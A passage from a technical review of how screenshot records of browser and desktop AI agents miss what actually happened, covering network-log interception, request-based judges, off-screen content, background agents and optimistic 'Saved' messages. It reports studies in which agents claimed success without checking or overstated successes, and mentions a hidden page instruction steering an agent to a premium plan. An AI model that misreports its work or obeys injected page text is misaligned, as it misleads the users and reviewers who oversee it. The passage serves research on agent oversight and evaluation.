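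While an agent attempted the task, software attached to the browser compared each outgoing request with this description. If a request matched, the software saved its contents and blocked it before it reached the server. All other requests went through.

The benchmark also kept five synchronized layers of recording:

- video of the whole session, at 15 frames per second
- a screenshot for each action
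- the HTTP traffic
- the agent's messages
- browser events such as clicks, key presses and scrolling

These layers made it possible to understand the Soko Glam run. The agent's messages end before it starts typing, but the browser events include the unfinished street address, and the network traffic includes the early checkout request.

The software blocked the committing request in every human reference run and raised no false alarms on navigation traffic, so a single request can be a workable stopping point on a wide range of real sites. But the descriptions came from the human runs, so the test doesn't show how well they cover other ways of completing a task. An agent that chose a different payment service might send a request that no description matched. Zhang and colleagues also excluded tasks whose irreversible effects couldn't be limited to one request.

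Agents can cause false alarms that didn't occur in the human runs. The early Soko Glam request matched the description, although the agent hadn't placed an order. The harness ends a run when it intercepts a match, so this false alarm may have stopped the agent while it was still entering the address. Zhang and colleagues instead present the run as a failure to make the final commitment.

### What a blocked request proves

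A blocked request shows what the browser tried to send, including details the page may not display. In a DoorDash task, Claude added a Big Mac and Chicken McNuggets to the cart, judged both items correct and reached the checkout page. But the intercepted request lacked the required cart identifier, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that no order had gone through. Screenshots of the cart and checkout page wouldn't show that the identifier was missing.

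The request doesn't prove that the order would have succeeded, because the software stopped it before the server could respond. An item might have been out of stock, or the login might have expired. For tasks that needed a card payment, the server would probably have rejected the order, since the researchers gave the agents a fake credit card. A server can also accept a request and store something different from what the browser sent.

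The request alone doesn't establish that the agent meant to send it, since a page script could have sent it. The browser events help distinguish the two cases because they record whether the agent had just clicked "Place order".

In an ordinary session, the request would reach the server and the log would include the response, which may contradict what the page shows. The section *Confirmations that differ from what was stored* covers this problem.

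### Do requests help a judge?

*WebRetriever* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2026) introduces NavEval, a judge that uses network requests to decide whether an agent completed a task. The judge also receives the task, the addresses of the pages visited, the agent's actions and the final screenshot. Requests are especially useful for searches and filters. For example, one task asks for AOL videos from the past week that last 5 to 20 minutes. The final screenshot might show a list of videos with the filter menu closed, but the request for that list would normally contain the chosen filters.

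The table compares NavEval with WebJudge, which selects key screenshots and was the best existing judge tested. The figures are averages over the same three agents.

| Model behind the judge | WebJudge's agreement with humans | NavEval's agreement with humans |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.7% | 86.4% |
| o4-mini | 76.7% | 89.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.2% | 91.5% |

With Claude and all five agents in the main comparison, NavEval agreed with human reviewers 91.2% of the time and WebJudge 81.0%, so NavEval disagreed with them less than half as often. This is a large improvement, particularly because the agents failed most tasks. A judge that always answered "failed" would have agreed with the humans on roughly 70 to 78% of runs, depending on the set of tasks.

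It's less clear how much of the gain came from the requests. NavEval filters them first, discarding traffic to other websites and fields with random values. Without this filter, agreement fell to 87.8%, still well above WebJudge. Dong and colleagues take this as a sign that the requests account for most of the gain. But they didn't test NavEval without any requests, so its own instructions and the list of page addresses could also explain some of the gain. NavEval reached 97.0% agreement on another benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, compared with 87.2% for the best alternative, but the two judges used different models.

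The results also provide little evidence about hidden side effects. Most of the tasks involve finding information, and the filter that makes NavEval more accurate would discard the request to the marketing company in the insurance example.

A judge with more evidence can still do badly. ClawBench's judge had access to all five layers, and it agreed with human reviewers on 93.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs but only 85.0% of GPT-5.4's. Failing every GPT-5.4 run would have produced 91.5% agreement, because the humans passed 8.5% of them.

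### Checking requests against fixed rules

*WebArena Verified*, a revised version of a benchmark of 812 browser tasks, uses rules rather than a language model to check network requests. ServiceNow's *Network Event-Based Evaluation*, part of the benchmark's documentation, describes rules for the address, method, response status, headers and submitted data. For example, a rule for a sales report can require the dates 1 to 28 February 2023 and ignore a session number that changes every time. Developers can rerun the rules on a saved log without reopening the website.

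According to ServiceNow's *Evaluation*, tasks that open a page or change something typically have such a rule, while tasks that only retrieve information may need just a check of the agent's answer. These rules replaced checks on the DOM, not on screenshots, so they don't provide another measure of how much requests add to a screenshot record.

ServiceNow also lists things that a network log can't verify, including the page's appearance, the text it displays and the state of its scripts. In the hotel example, the log would show the cancellation, but only the screenshot would show that the agent saw a page still marked "confirmed".

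A fixed rule that looks for a specific request can also miss a success. Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, tested an agent that writes a program to carry out each task, often by calling a website's programming interface directly. To recognise a new forum post, the benchmark might look for a particular POST request from the browser and a response with status 302, but the agent could create the correct post without sending that request. Chow and colleagues therefore checked the resulting state of the website or the agent's answer. A reviewer who searches a log only for the expected request could wrongly conclude that nothing happened.

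The 302 status also doesn't prove that the site saved the form. It tells the browser to load another page, which many sites do after saving a form. But a site may send it to redirect a logged-out user to the login page, in which case the site has probably saved nothing.

### One request among hundreds

Even a complete network log can be hard to use because of its size. *Software Testing at the Network Layer* (Mughal, Bilal and Fatima, 2026) reports on 108 page loads recorded on 18 production websites. One utility site made 2,684 requests in one page load, 447 times as many as the simplest site. On 72% of the sites, more than a fifth of the traffic involved third parties.

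Each visit started with an empty cache, so a returning visitor's browser might send fewer requests. But the sample may also leave out some of the busiest pages. Mughal and colleagues had to drop six of their 30 candidate sites because the pages didn't finish loading within 90 seconds, and five of those six relied heavily on scripts.

Whole tasks in ClawBench produced similar numbers. The median human run had 777 requests and lasted 266 seconds, or roughly three requests per second. With a screenshot every 4 seconds, there would be about 12 requests between images. Claude Sonnet 4.6's median was 710 requests.

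Keeping only the methods that can change something removes many of these, but far from all. Apart from the committing requests, Zhang and colleagues counted 177,687 POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE requests, and sorted them by purpose:

| Purpose | Share |
|---|---|
| Third-party tracking and advertising | 57.1% |
| Checks by content delivery networks, and reads sent as POST | 41.5% |
| Logging in | 0.7% |
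| Shopping cart or session state | 0.2% |
| Form validation | 0.2% |
| Contains a word such as "submit", "checkout" or "payment" | 0.26% |

The last row amounts to 464 requests. The researchers inspected them and found payment forms loading, checkout proposals and price previews, but nothing that committed an irreversible step. Only 111 of the 1,224 agent runs triggered the software that blocks requests that commit such a step. Even if all 111 blocked requests also contained such a word, about four in five search results would be false leads.

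A word search can also miss what a reviewer needs. The hotel cancellation wouldn't be in this table because it was a GET request. The message to the marketing company in the insurance example would fall under tracking, the largest category, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how many tracking requests contained text the agent had typed.

In ClawBench, a person had already completed each task and identified the request to look for. Most reviewers don't have that advantage and may not know what kind of side effect to expect. They could search the log for the user's email address, but this would find the marketing company's request only if the script sent the address as plain text, and tracking scripts often scramble it first.

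## Off-screen page regions, hidden tabs and background windows

A screenshot can be sharp and well timed and still leave out most of what was open when the harness took it. The missing content can be in several places:

| Where the content is | Example | What would bring it into a screenshot |
|---|---|---|
| Further down the page, or in a box with its own scrollbar | A refund policy below an order form | Scrolling |
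| Collapsed or covered | A fee behind "Show details" | Opening the section, or closing whatever is on top |
| In another tab | A receipt that opened in a new tab | Switching tabs |
| In another window, desktop or process | An email program behind the browser, or a command running without a window | Switching windows, though a command without a window never appears |

Agents often scroll and switch tabs as they work, so much of the content hidden in one screenshot appears in a later one. The screenshots still miss content that the agent had no reason to look at, or didn't need to see in order to act.

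### How much of a page the screenshots cover

If a page is 6,000 pixels tall and the viewport is 900, one screenshot shows 15% of the page. The other 85% often includes the terms, optional extras with boxes already ticked, and the total.

Suppose an agent is booking a ferry. It fills in the passenger's name near the top of the form and presses Enter, which in many web forms submits the form. Further down the page, off screen, a box for cancellation insurance was already ticked. The next screenshot shows a booking number, so the box doesn't appear in any screenshot.

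If a site rejects a form and shows the error message at the top of the page while the viewport is at the bottom, the screenshots from before and after the agent clicks Submit may be identical. A reviewer could easily conclude that the agent missed the button.

Screenshots taken while scrolling can still miss parts of a page. Anthropic's guide *Browser use tool* describes a toolset for agents that work inside web pages. It lets Claude scroll by 1 to 10 notches of the mouse wheel at a time, with 3 as the default. If each notch moves the page 100 pixels, an agent using the default needs 17 scrolls to reach the bottom of the 6,000-pixel page. With 10 notches it needs only six, but each full scroll moves the page 1,000 pixels, more than the viewport's height. Even with a screenshot after every scroll, the record would miss five 100-pixel strips, each tall enough to contain a ticked box and its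 label.

A box with its own scrollbar can hide even more. If it displays 200 pixels of a 3,000-pixel contract, a screenshot that includes the whole box shows about 7% of the contract.

### Acting where the picture does not reach

An agent that clicks by coordinates needs its target on the screen, but one that works through the page's structure doesn't. Anthropic's browser tool can return a text list of the page's elements, each with a reference such as "ref_2" that Claude can use to click it. In the guide's first example, Claude opens a documentation page, receives a list of its links and can follow one without any screenshot.

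Only two of the tool's 31 operations, screenshot and zoom, have to return an image. Anthropic recommends reading the page's structure before taking a screenshot, partly because the text often uses fewer tokens. A session that follows this advice could produce very few screenshots.

The tool can also set a form field's value directly. It has two other operations, both off by default, one to attach a file without opening a file chooser and one to run JavaScript in the page. Browser software often scrolls an element into view before clicking it, so a later screenshot may show the area around a "Submit" button. But the page can skip everything in between, and setting a value or running a script may not scroll the page at all.

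A capture of the browser's viewport doesn't include some dropdown menus because the operating system draws them. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) recommends using the keyboard, JavaScript or the DOM for such menus. The screenshots would then show the field before and after the choice, but not the options the agent didn't choose.

Most operations in the browser tool can target a specific tab, so Claude can fill in a form in one tab while another is in front. The tool's screenshots show only the page, so a reviewer can't see the address bar or how many tabs are open.

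In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude clicks a "Pricing" link and the page opens it in a new tab that Claude didn't ask for. The original tab stays in front, so a screenshot would show the same documentation page as before, as if the click had failed. In another, Claude clicks a link to a price list, and the file finishes downloading while the harness is taking a later screenshot. The image shows the web page, and the accompanying text gives the file's name, location and size.

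The harness reports both events in a block of text that lists the open tabs and any downloads, so a developer can recover the events by saving these blocks with the images. But if a tab opens during an action that fails, Anthropic's format doesn't allow the harness to report it with that action. The tab appears in the next list instead, and a reviewer has to work out where it came from.

Many agents can also work without the graphical interface. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude first tries a direct connection to the service, then a shell command, then the browser extension, and controls the screen only if none of these apply. OpenAI notes that its agent Codex may use a plugin instead of the visible app, even when the user has named the app. Direct connections are faster and more precise, but a message sent through a plugin never appears in a compose window, and screenshots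 of such a session mostly cover the parts of the task that no other tool could do. A reviewer may find changed files by inspecting the machine afterwards, but a sent message may leave no trace there.

### Agents that work behind the user's windows

Some desktop agents work in the background, so the user's own view of the screen doesn't fill the gaps either:

| Agent | Where it works | What the user sees meanwhile |
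|---|---|---|
| Codex on a Mac | Background windows | The apps they are using |
| Codex on a locked Mac | The unlocked desktop, behind a cover | A covered display |
| Codex on Windows | The active desktop | The agent's work |
| Claude Code on a Mac | The active desktop, with other apps hidden | The agent's work and the terminal |
| Claude Cowork's browser | A side panel in the desktop app | The panel, or whatever else they are doing |
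| Agent workspace in Windows (preview) | A separate Windows session | Their own desktop |

According to Cult of Mac, Codex has its own cursor on a Mac, and several agents can run at once while the user keeps working. Vaughan (2026) explains in *Codex Computer Use on Windows* that the Windows version instead takes over the desktop for the whole task because it relies on capturing the visible screen.

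An agent can control a program in the background by sending it input without bringing its window to the front. *Inside macOS window internals* (Bonacci, 2026) describes an open-source driver that does this for any Mac app without moving the user's cursor or changing the focus. A screenshot of the whole display might then show only the user's work, so the harness has to capture the agent's window separately. If it captures only that window, the screenshot won't show a warning from another program.

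A good record matters most in Codex's locked mode, where nobody standing next to the machine can see what the agent is doing. The mode temporarily unlocks the Mac and covers every display, which protects the user's privacy, and locks the Mac again if anyone touches the keyboard or mouse. OpenAI says ChatGPT's data controls apply to the screenshots, but doesn't describe a replay that the user can check. Codex has a review pane, but changes made through a desktop app may not appear there until the app saves them to disk and the project tracks the file.

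In Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), each agent gets its own Windows account and desktop. Microsoft says administrators can follow the actions of these accounts in the usual event logs. This is an advantage over screenshots, because a screenshot of a renamed folder doesn't show whether the agent or the user renamed it. Microsoft also lists a tamper-evident audit log among its principles, but says only that Windows "should" be able to provide one.

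Anthropic's *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork* describes a browser separate from the user's, so Claude doesn't see the user's tabs. The user can also direct Claude from a phone while the desktop app is open elsewhere. In Claude Code, by contrast, the user watches the screen as Claude works. The user can see the terminal window, but the screenshots leave it out so that Claude never reads its own output.

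Microsoft's documentation for Copilot Studio, its product for building business agents, describes a record that includes a replay made of screenshots and the type, coordinates and time of each action. Microsoft keeps these logs for seven days by default, and customers can choose to log everything except the screenshots. Microsoft claims that the replay and logs show "exactly what the agent saw and did". This is reasonable for a click on a visible button, but when the agent submits a form, the coordinates of the click don't show that a ticked box further down was also submitted.

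### Text the agent read that the image omits

An agent can also receive more of a page than its screenshots show. Anthropic's browser tool can return elements from outside the viewport, and Anthropic's Chrome extension has permission to read a page's text by script. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* describes a similar Mac feature, the Appshot, which sends ChatGPT a screenshot of a window and any text the app makes available.

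Suppose a user asks for the cheapest hotel with parking. The screenshot shows one hotel at $90 and another at $110, both with a parking symbol, and the agent books the second. The agent has read further down the page that parking costs $30 at the first hotel and is free at the second. The agent chose correctly, but a reviewer with only the screenshot would probably report a mistake.

The missing text could also be an attack. If a page contains a hidden instruction to choose the premium plan, the screenshot shows an ordinary page, and the agent picks the expensive plan for no visible reason. A reviewer might blame the agent's poor judgment and let it return to the same site.

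Saving the text that the harness returned to the model would capture most of what the screenshots miss here, and it takes little space. Anthropic's guide limits each structured reading of a page to 50,000 characters. Reloading the page later is less reliable because its owner may have changed it. A reviewer can find the parking charge or the hidden instruction in the saved text, though the text doesn't prove which sentence influenced the agent.

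### Details lost when the harness shrinks the image

Content inside a screenshot can still be too small to read. Anthropic limits images to 1,568 pixels on the longer side and 1.15 million pixels in total for its Claude 4.6 models, and to 2,576 pixels and 3.75 million for Opus 4.7. In Anthropic's example, a 16-pixel checkbox on a 3840 by 2160 display is about 5 pixels wide after the harness shrinks the image to 1280 by 720. At that size, it may be impossible to tell whether the box is ticked.

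Text loses detail in the same way. On that display, a price in 12-pixel type has digits about 9 pixels high, which shrink to 3. An "8" has three horizontal strokes and two gaps, so it takes at least five rows of pixels to draw clearly. With three rows, $1,800 could look like $1,300.

The loss depends on the display as well as the limit. Claude Code shrinks a 16-inch MacBook Pro's screen from 3456 by 2234 pixels to about 1372 by 887. But this Mac normally draws text at twice the pixel size, so the same digits shrink from about 17 pixels to about 7, which is usually legible. OpenAI recommends a setting that preserves images of up to 10.24 million pixels, enough for the full 3840 by 2160 display.

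A harness can preserve detail in the record by saving each screenshot before shrinking it. It should keep the smaller version too, because a reviewer who sees only the original might blame the agent for ignoring a warning that was unreadable in the version the agent saw. It should also save any zoomed images, which may be the only evidence that the agent read the small print.

### Capturing the whole page

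Many browser automation tools can capture a page from top to bottom in one image. On a long static page, this raises coverage from 15% to 100%, and in the ferry example it would include the insurance box. But it doesn't work for everything outside the viewport:

| Content | What a full-page capture includes |
|---|---|
| The lower part of a static page | All of it |
| A contract in a box with its own scrollbar | The part displayed in the box |
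| A list that loads as the agent scrolls | The items loaded so far |
| A collapsed section | Its heading |
| Other tabs and windows | Nothing |

Lists are especially hard to capture because many sites keep only the rows near the viewport in the DOM and replace them as the user scrolls. A capture of an inbox with 2,000 messages might contain 20 of them and a lot of blank space. The harness would need to record each of the other tabs separately, which the section *Which additional logs close which gap* covers.

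Tall images also lose more detail when scaled down. If the 6,000-pixel page is 1,440 pixels wide, the harness would have to shrink the capture to 26% of its size for a Claude 4.6 model, or 43% for Opus 4.7. Digits 11 pixels high would shrink to about 3 or 5 pixels. A human reviewer can open the original file, but a screenshot judge with these limits would need the page split into several images.

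The full image has almost seven times as many pixels as an ordinary screenshot, so saving one after every action would be wasteful. Saving one just before the agent submits a form would provide most of the benefit, but the harness would have to detect when the agent is about to submit.

Taking a screenshot can also change the page. Some tools scroll to the bottom first so that late-loading images appear, and a site may treat this as a person reading the page. In the earlier hotel example, a script prefetched every link that came into view, including the one that cancelled the booking. If that link was further down the page, the agent might never have scrolled to it, and the harness would have triggered the cancellation by scrolling down to take the screenshot.

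## Confirmations that differ from what was stored

Even a screenshot of the whole page can include a false confirmation. The page may have displayed "Saved" before the server received anything, or the server may have stored something different from what the page shows.

### Stages of an online action

Suppose an agent changes the delivery address on an order. The change goes through five stages:

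1. **Accepted by the page.** The field displays the new address, which so far exists only in the browser.
2. **Sent.** The browser sends a request containing the address.
3. **Received.** The request reaches the server.
4. **Committed.** The server checks the request and stores the address in its database.
5. **Final.** Nothing in the normal course of business will undo the change. Here, that point comes when the parcel leaves with the new address on its label.

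*Ultraverse* (2022) describes a system for changing past actions in a web application and working out the effects. It sets out the simplest design, in which the server updates its database and then returns a result such as "Success". If the page waits for this result before displaying "Saved", the message refers to the fourth stage. But developers can make the page display "Saved" at any stage, and a screenshot doesn't show which one they chose.

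| Message | Earliest stage it may refer to | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Saved" beside a field | Accepted by the page | The server rejects the change |
| "Sending" | Sent | The connection fails |
| "We have your application" | Received | A later check rejects it |
| "Order placed", with an order number | Usually committed | The payment fails, or the item is out of stock |
| "Delivered" | Usually final | The customer returns the item |

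"Order placed" is harder to interpret without an order number. One shop may display that message when its server receives the order, and another only after the bank approves the payment.

### Optimistic interfaces

An optimistic interface displays an action as done before the server has confirmed it. *Cognibit* (2026) describes how this works in a game where players capture territory:

1. The game gives the player's action an ID and keeps a copy of what the screen displayed before it.
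2. It displays the zone as captured.
3. It sends the change to the server.
4. If the server accepts the change, the game deletes the copy.
5. If another player claimed the zone first, the game restores the old display and applies the server's version.

Changes in this game take 3 to 5 seconds to reach other devices, so waiting for confirmation would make every move feel slow. Most requests in an ordinary application succeed, so most users get a faster interface and never notice that it shows results before they are confirmed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the same method for approving an AI agent's actions. The interface displays a request as "approved" as soon as a person accepts it, before the server has processed the approval, so a screenshot of that word doesn't prove that the approval went through.

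When the server rejects a change, the old value reappears on the screen. In the *Hitchhiker's Guide* design, an error also appears, but it may come late. *Cognibit* tries up to three times, with growing pauses in between, before it notifies the player. If each attempt took 5 seconds to fail, with pauses of 1 and 2 seconds, the player would find out after 18 seconds, by which time an agent would probably be on another page.

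Suppose a company asks an agent to remove a former employee's access to a shared folder, then update a calendar in another tab:

| Time after the click | What happens | What the screenshots show |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | The agent clicks "Remove" beside the name | Nothing |
| 0.1 s | The name disappears, "Saved" appears and the browser sends the request | Nothing |
| 1.0 s | The harness takes a screenshot | A list without the name, and "Saved" |
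| 7.0 s | The agent switches to the calendar | Nothing |
| 8.0 s | The harness takes a screenshot | The calendar |
| 10.1 s | The overloaded server returns an error | Nothing |
| 10.2 s | The page puts the name back without a message | Nothing |

The former employee still has access. If the server had accepted the change, the session would have produced the same two screenshots, so no reviewer or screenshot judge could tell the two sessions apart. An error message at 10.2 seconds wouldn't have helped either, because its tab was no longer in front.

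If the agent had opened the calendar in the same tab, the script that restores the name would have stopped running. Leaving a page can also cancel a request that the browser is still sending, so an agent that leaves quickly can itself cause the failure.

A false confirmation goes uncorrected in the record if the last screenshot of the page falls between the message and its correction:

$$t_{\text{message}} \le t_{\text{last screenshot}} < t_{\text{correction}}$$

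Harnesses often wait between half a second and 3 seconds before taking a screenshot, so the screenshot can easily fall within this period. Waiting for the screen to settle, as NightWatch does, could make this more likely, because an optimistic page has already displayed the expected result and settles almost at once.

### Queues, expired logins and old copies

Servers often put slow jobs in a queue and reply immediately. If an agent uploads a file of 500 supplier payments, the page may display "Upload successful" before the server has processed any of them. The server might later reject 12 for invalid account numbers and report this in an email that arrives after the session.

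Some email programs display "Message sent" but hold the message for several seconds so that the user can cancel it. This is usually harmless, but if the program holds the message on the agent's machine, and the developer shuts that machine down as soon as the agent reports success, the message may never be sent.

A page can also stay open after the user's login has expired. If the agent keeps writing in an online document, its text stays on the screen while the server rejects every autosave. Unless the page displays a warning, the screenshots show a finished document, and the missing paragraphs become obvious only when someone reopens it.

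Reloading the page is a sensible way to check that a change was saved, but it can also mislead. The browser may show a cached copy from before the change, which makes a successful change look like a failure. Some web applications also keep unsent changes in the browser's storage and show them after a reload, so a change the server never received can look saved on the agent's machine.

### Edits that the agent never saved or applied

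The screen can display the right value before the agent has finished the step that stores it. In a spreadsheet, for example, a number typed into a cell isn't part of the sheet until the agent presses Enter or moves to another cell. Even saving the file may not be enough. If the file's folder synchronises with a server and the developer deletes the machine before the upload finishes, the file may have been saved to the agent's disk but never reach the user.

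Agents don't always check whether a confirmation matches what was stored. *GUI vs. CLI* (2026), which compares agents that use graphical interfaces with agents that use commands, describes several sessions in which a graphical agent took plausible steps and declared success without checking the saved state or the exported file. The paper doesn't report how often the file was missing or wrong.

A model that compares screenshots can look for visible warnings. *EchoPath* (2026), a memory system that lets agents reuse earlier work, includes a verifier whose instructions mention marks for unsaved changes. The verifier can also label a step "pending" if the operation still seems to be settling, which is more accurate than forcing every step into success or failure. But it can mark a step as successful when the later screenshot shows the expected result, and an optimistic interface would show that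 result even if the server later rejected the change.

The best data on unapplied changes comes from *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The August 2026 version has 2,910 short web tasks covering 97 kinds of interface component, such as date pickers and sliders. In one task, the agent must filter a table of invoices to show late payments in euros by choosing "Late" and "EUR" and then clicking the "Apply" button for that table, which sits between two similar ones. A program checks the committed end state, so an agent that chooses both values without clicking "Apply" fails.

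Guan and colleagues sorted the failed runs by cause in two ways:

| Method | Failed runs | Share with a missing commit or confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules applied to action logs, five models | 8,864 | 11.6% |
| A language model reading the logs and screenshots, one model | 2,752 | 20.0% |

These figures are shares of failed runs. Most runs succeeded, so the first figure is about 2.5% of all runs in the same settings. The second is about 5 or 6% of all runs by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, depending on which settings the count covers. The rate must be higher among tasks that need a button such as "Apply" or "Save", since many of the 2,910 tasks don't.

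Both methods involve some guesswork. The fixed rules start from a likely cause for each kind of component and adjust it if the log contains evidence of a different one. When a second language model reviewed 20 example failures in detail, it changed the category of five.

When a filter hasn't been applied, the table also often still lists invoices that don't match it, which a careful reviewer might notice in a screenshot. An unapplied change on a settings page is harder to notice, because the chosen value can look the same before and after the agent applies it.

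ComponentBench's checking program reads the state of the page, not a database on a server, so "committed" means the component has accepted the value. This is closer to the first stage of an online action than the fourth. The benchmark is useful for finding agents that forget to click "Apply", but it can't measure how often a server rejects a change after an agent clicks it.

### Errors displayed after a change went through

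A page can also report an error after the server has stored an order, if the connection drops before the reply reaches the browser. The page displays "Something went wrong", the agent clicks "Pay" again, and this time "Order placed" appears. The screenshots show one failure followed by one success, but the user has paid twice.

Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, tested this problem with simulated tools. They describe each action by the reply $r$ that the agent receives and the change from state $S$ to state $S'$. A tool is "atomic", in their terms, if the reply always reflects the change:

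$$r \equiv (S \to S')$$

The researchers introduced four faults that break the link between the confirmation and the stored record. The reply could time out after the tool had acted, a check could read old data, only part of a change could go through, or another process could alter the record. In one task the agent had to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message, and in the other it had to record an invoice.

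The table gives the share of runs in which the agent repeated an action it should have done once. Each figure comes from 25 runs, all with Gemini Flash-Lite.

| Level of faults | Customer task, retry at once | Customer task, check first | Invoice task, retry at once | Invoice task, check first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 0% | 32% | 0% |
| Medium | 44% | 16% | 52% | 16% |
| High | 72% | 20% | 76% | 20% |

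Checking first clearly helped, but the test setup favored it. Mansoor and colleagues instructed the other agent to retry without checking, so these figures don't show how often an agent would do that on its own. Faults, including a 35% chance of a timeout, were also far more common than in most real services.

Checking didn't prevent all the duplicates, probably because the agent sometimes read old data and wrongly concluded that the action had failed. In a separate test at the medium level, an agent that checked but never retried produced duplicates in about 20% of runs, compared with 28% for one that checked and then retried if the action seemed to have failed. It also completed more tasks, about 80% compared with 72%. These differences may be due to chance, but checking first doesn't eliminate the risk of an unnecessary retry.

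Software that sends requests directly can reduce this risk with an idempotency key, a label that lets the server recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. The agent in the payment example can't add a key by clicking, so it depends on the shop's page to do so. If the page creates a new key each time it loads, reloading the form and submitting it again looks like a second order to the server.

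An interface can also fail to display a successful change and report no error. *LiveUIBench* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested small applications that AI agents generate and run, such as a shopping list connected to an Amazon-like service. In some cases, the recorded service actions passed their checks but the displayed result didn't. For 27 additional tasks, the benchmark looks up the stored record by its ID, because an on-screen message shows only that the interface responded. AI-generated applications may have more of these mismatches than established websites, so the results can't be used to estimate how often they occur on the web.

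### How agents respond to delays and server errors

Kara, Faisal and Nath (2025), in *WAREX*, studied what agents do when a website visibly fails. WAREX, released in October 2025, places a proxy between the agent and the website. The proxy keeps one encrypted connection to each, so it can read the traffic and change selected responses without altering the agent or the site. The researchers used it to create three kinds of fault:

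- a network error, with a 10-second delay and an error page in place of the content
- a server error with status code 500
- a 10-second delay in loading scripts, which could leave buttons missing or unresponsive

They tested agents based on GPT-4o on three existing benchmarks, with 1,415 tasks in total. The table gives success rates, including those for agents prompted to refresh the page after a temporary error.

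| Benchmark | No fault | Network error | Network error, told to refresh | Server error | Server error, told to refresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 12.4% | 3.7% | 7.1% | 5.3% | 9.0% |
| REAL | 17.0% | 4.5% | 3.6% | 7.1% | 8.9% |
| WebVoyager | 42.0% | 2.0% | 41.0% | 30.0% | 41.0% |

On WebArena, the agent took about 13 steps per task without a fault and about 3 with one, so it seems to have given up early in many runs. The advice to refresh restored almost all the lost performance on WebVoyager but much less on the other two. Even without that advice, WebVoyager's agent coped better with server errors, because its software sent it to Google when a page failed.

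Delaying scripts barely affected success on WebVoyager, which was 2 points higher than without the delays. Kara and colleagues think this is because WebVoyager's live websites load many scripts, so delaying five of them matters less. On WebArena and REAL, delays of more than 5 seconds noticeably reduced success.

These tests don't measure false confirmations, because the agent sees an error when something fails. They were also run on a 2024 model that failed most tasks even without faults. They do show that agents may react badly to errors. The suggested fix, refreshing the page, is safe when the agent is only reading, but it can resend a form the agent has already submitted. Browsers usually ask before resending, but an agent told to refresh might accept. Kara and colleagues don't report how many actions the agents repeated.

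Later work found a smaller effect with newer models. In *StressWeb*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 149 tasks across ten websites they had generated. When each click or text entry had a 35% chance of failing, the average share of checkpoints the agents passed fell from 54.3% to 46.1%. People still passed every checkpoint, but needed about ten steps instead of seven. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because partial credit for checkpoints makes the drop look smaller than counting only whole tasks would.

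The share of runs in which an agent repeated exactly the same action rose from 58.4% to 83.2%. In this test, repeating a failed click was often the right response. Repeating the click would create duplicates, however, on a site where the first click had worked and only the reply was missing.

Bai and colleagues also changed some buttons so that the first click only highlighted an item and a second click carried out the action. With changes like this, agents claimed up to 5.3 times as many successes as they achieved. The highlight may have looked enough like a response that the agents moved on, but the experiment doesn't establish what convinced them.

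Most of these studies assume that the fault will pass. *AgentHeal* (2026) criticises this assumption and tests agents on lasting barriers such as login walls and removed pages. *RealGUINoise* (2026) includes an error page with a "retry" button that always leads back to the same error. In both, the agent can see a barrier, so it has a reason to doubt that it succeeded. None of these tests covers a page that displays "Saved" when the server has rejected the change.

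### Whether confirmations are usually right

These failures are probably rarer for orders than for small settings. A shop that often displayed "Order placed" for orders it hadn't stored would lose sales and receive complaints, so its developers have a strong reason to get the page right. An order number is especially good evidence, because the server normally creates it when it stores the order. A "Saved" message or a switch that moves to "on" is weaker evidence, because it can appear without any reply from the server. Errors in small settings may also go unreported for months, so developers have less pressure to fix them.

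The quantity that would settle this is

$$q = \frac{\text{confirmations for changes the server didn't store as displayed}}{\text{all confirmations displayed}}$$

No published study appears to have measured how often confirmations differ from what was stored, for either people or agents. Measuring this would require a large sample of confirmations from ordinary sessions on many websites, each paired with a check of the stored data once the change should be final. Researchers would need to report separate rates for purchases, messages and settings. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, they would need about 15,000 confirmations to estimate it to within half its value. Companies that run large websites could measure the rate by comparing their databases with logs of what each page displayed.

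The closest measurement is in *LegacyWorld* (Reintjes, Chand and colleagues, 2026), which compared what agents reported with what the software had stored. Six agents attempted 28 Windows tasks, including registering dental patients and exporting reports. After each run, a program checked databases, files or returned values, depending on the task. A run counted as an "invalid success" if the agent reported success but the result failed the check. With instructions written by experts, 0 to 28.6% of runs were invalid successes, depending on the agent.

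Across all six agents, 97 runs ended in a reported success, and 19 of those, about one in five, were invalid. Claude Opus 4.6 had 3 invalid successes out of 25, and Kimi K2.5 had 8 out of 20. GPT-5.4 had none, but that rate is misleading because the agent completed only one task and reported failure on the rest.

This is much too high an estimate of $q$, because the reports came from the agents, not the software. In one run, an agent reported that it had added a patient, but the database contained the insurance number 4212505 instead of 1234567890. The screen may well have displayed the wrong number too, in which case a reviewer could have found the mistake in the screenshots. Reintjes and colleagues also count wrong answers to lookup tasks as invalid successes, even if the stored data didn't change.

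A low rate could still matter for an agent that makes many changes. Suppose $q$ is 1 in 1,000 and an agent makes 50 confirmed changes a day. The chance of at least one false confirmation in 30 days is

$$1 - 0.999^{1500} \approx 78\%$$

The rate is invented, and real failures tend to cluster during outages, so some users would get no false confirmations and others several. Most would probably be trivial, but a reviewer can't tell from the screenshots which confirmations were false, so the serious ones would look as reliable as the rest.

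A rate measured in people might also be too low for agents. Developers may shut down an agent's machine before a change finishes uploading, and some websites treat automated visitors differently. For example, some contact forms include a field that people can't see but automated software may fill in. If the field contains anything, the site discards the message but still displays "Thank you". An agent that fills in forms through the DOM could fill in this field too, and its screenshots would show a normal confirmation for a message that nobody received.

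## How often screenshots hide a consequential step

Suppose researchers logged everything that happened in a set of agent sessions and used the logs to list every consequential step. The hidden share would be

$$h = \frac{\text{steps that a careful reader can't establish from the screenshots}}{\text{all consequential steps in the complete logs}}$$

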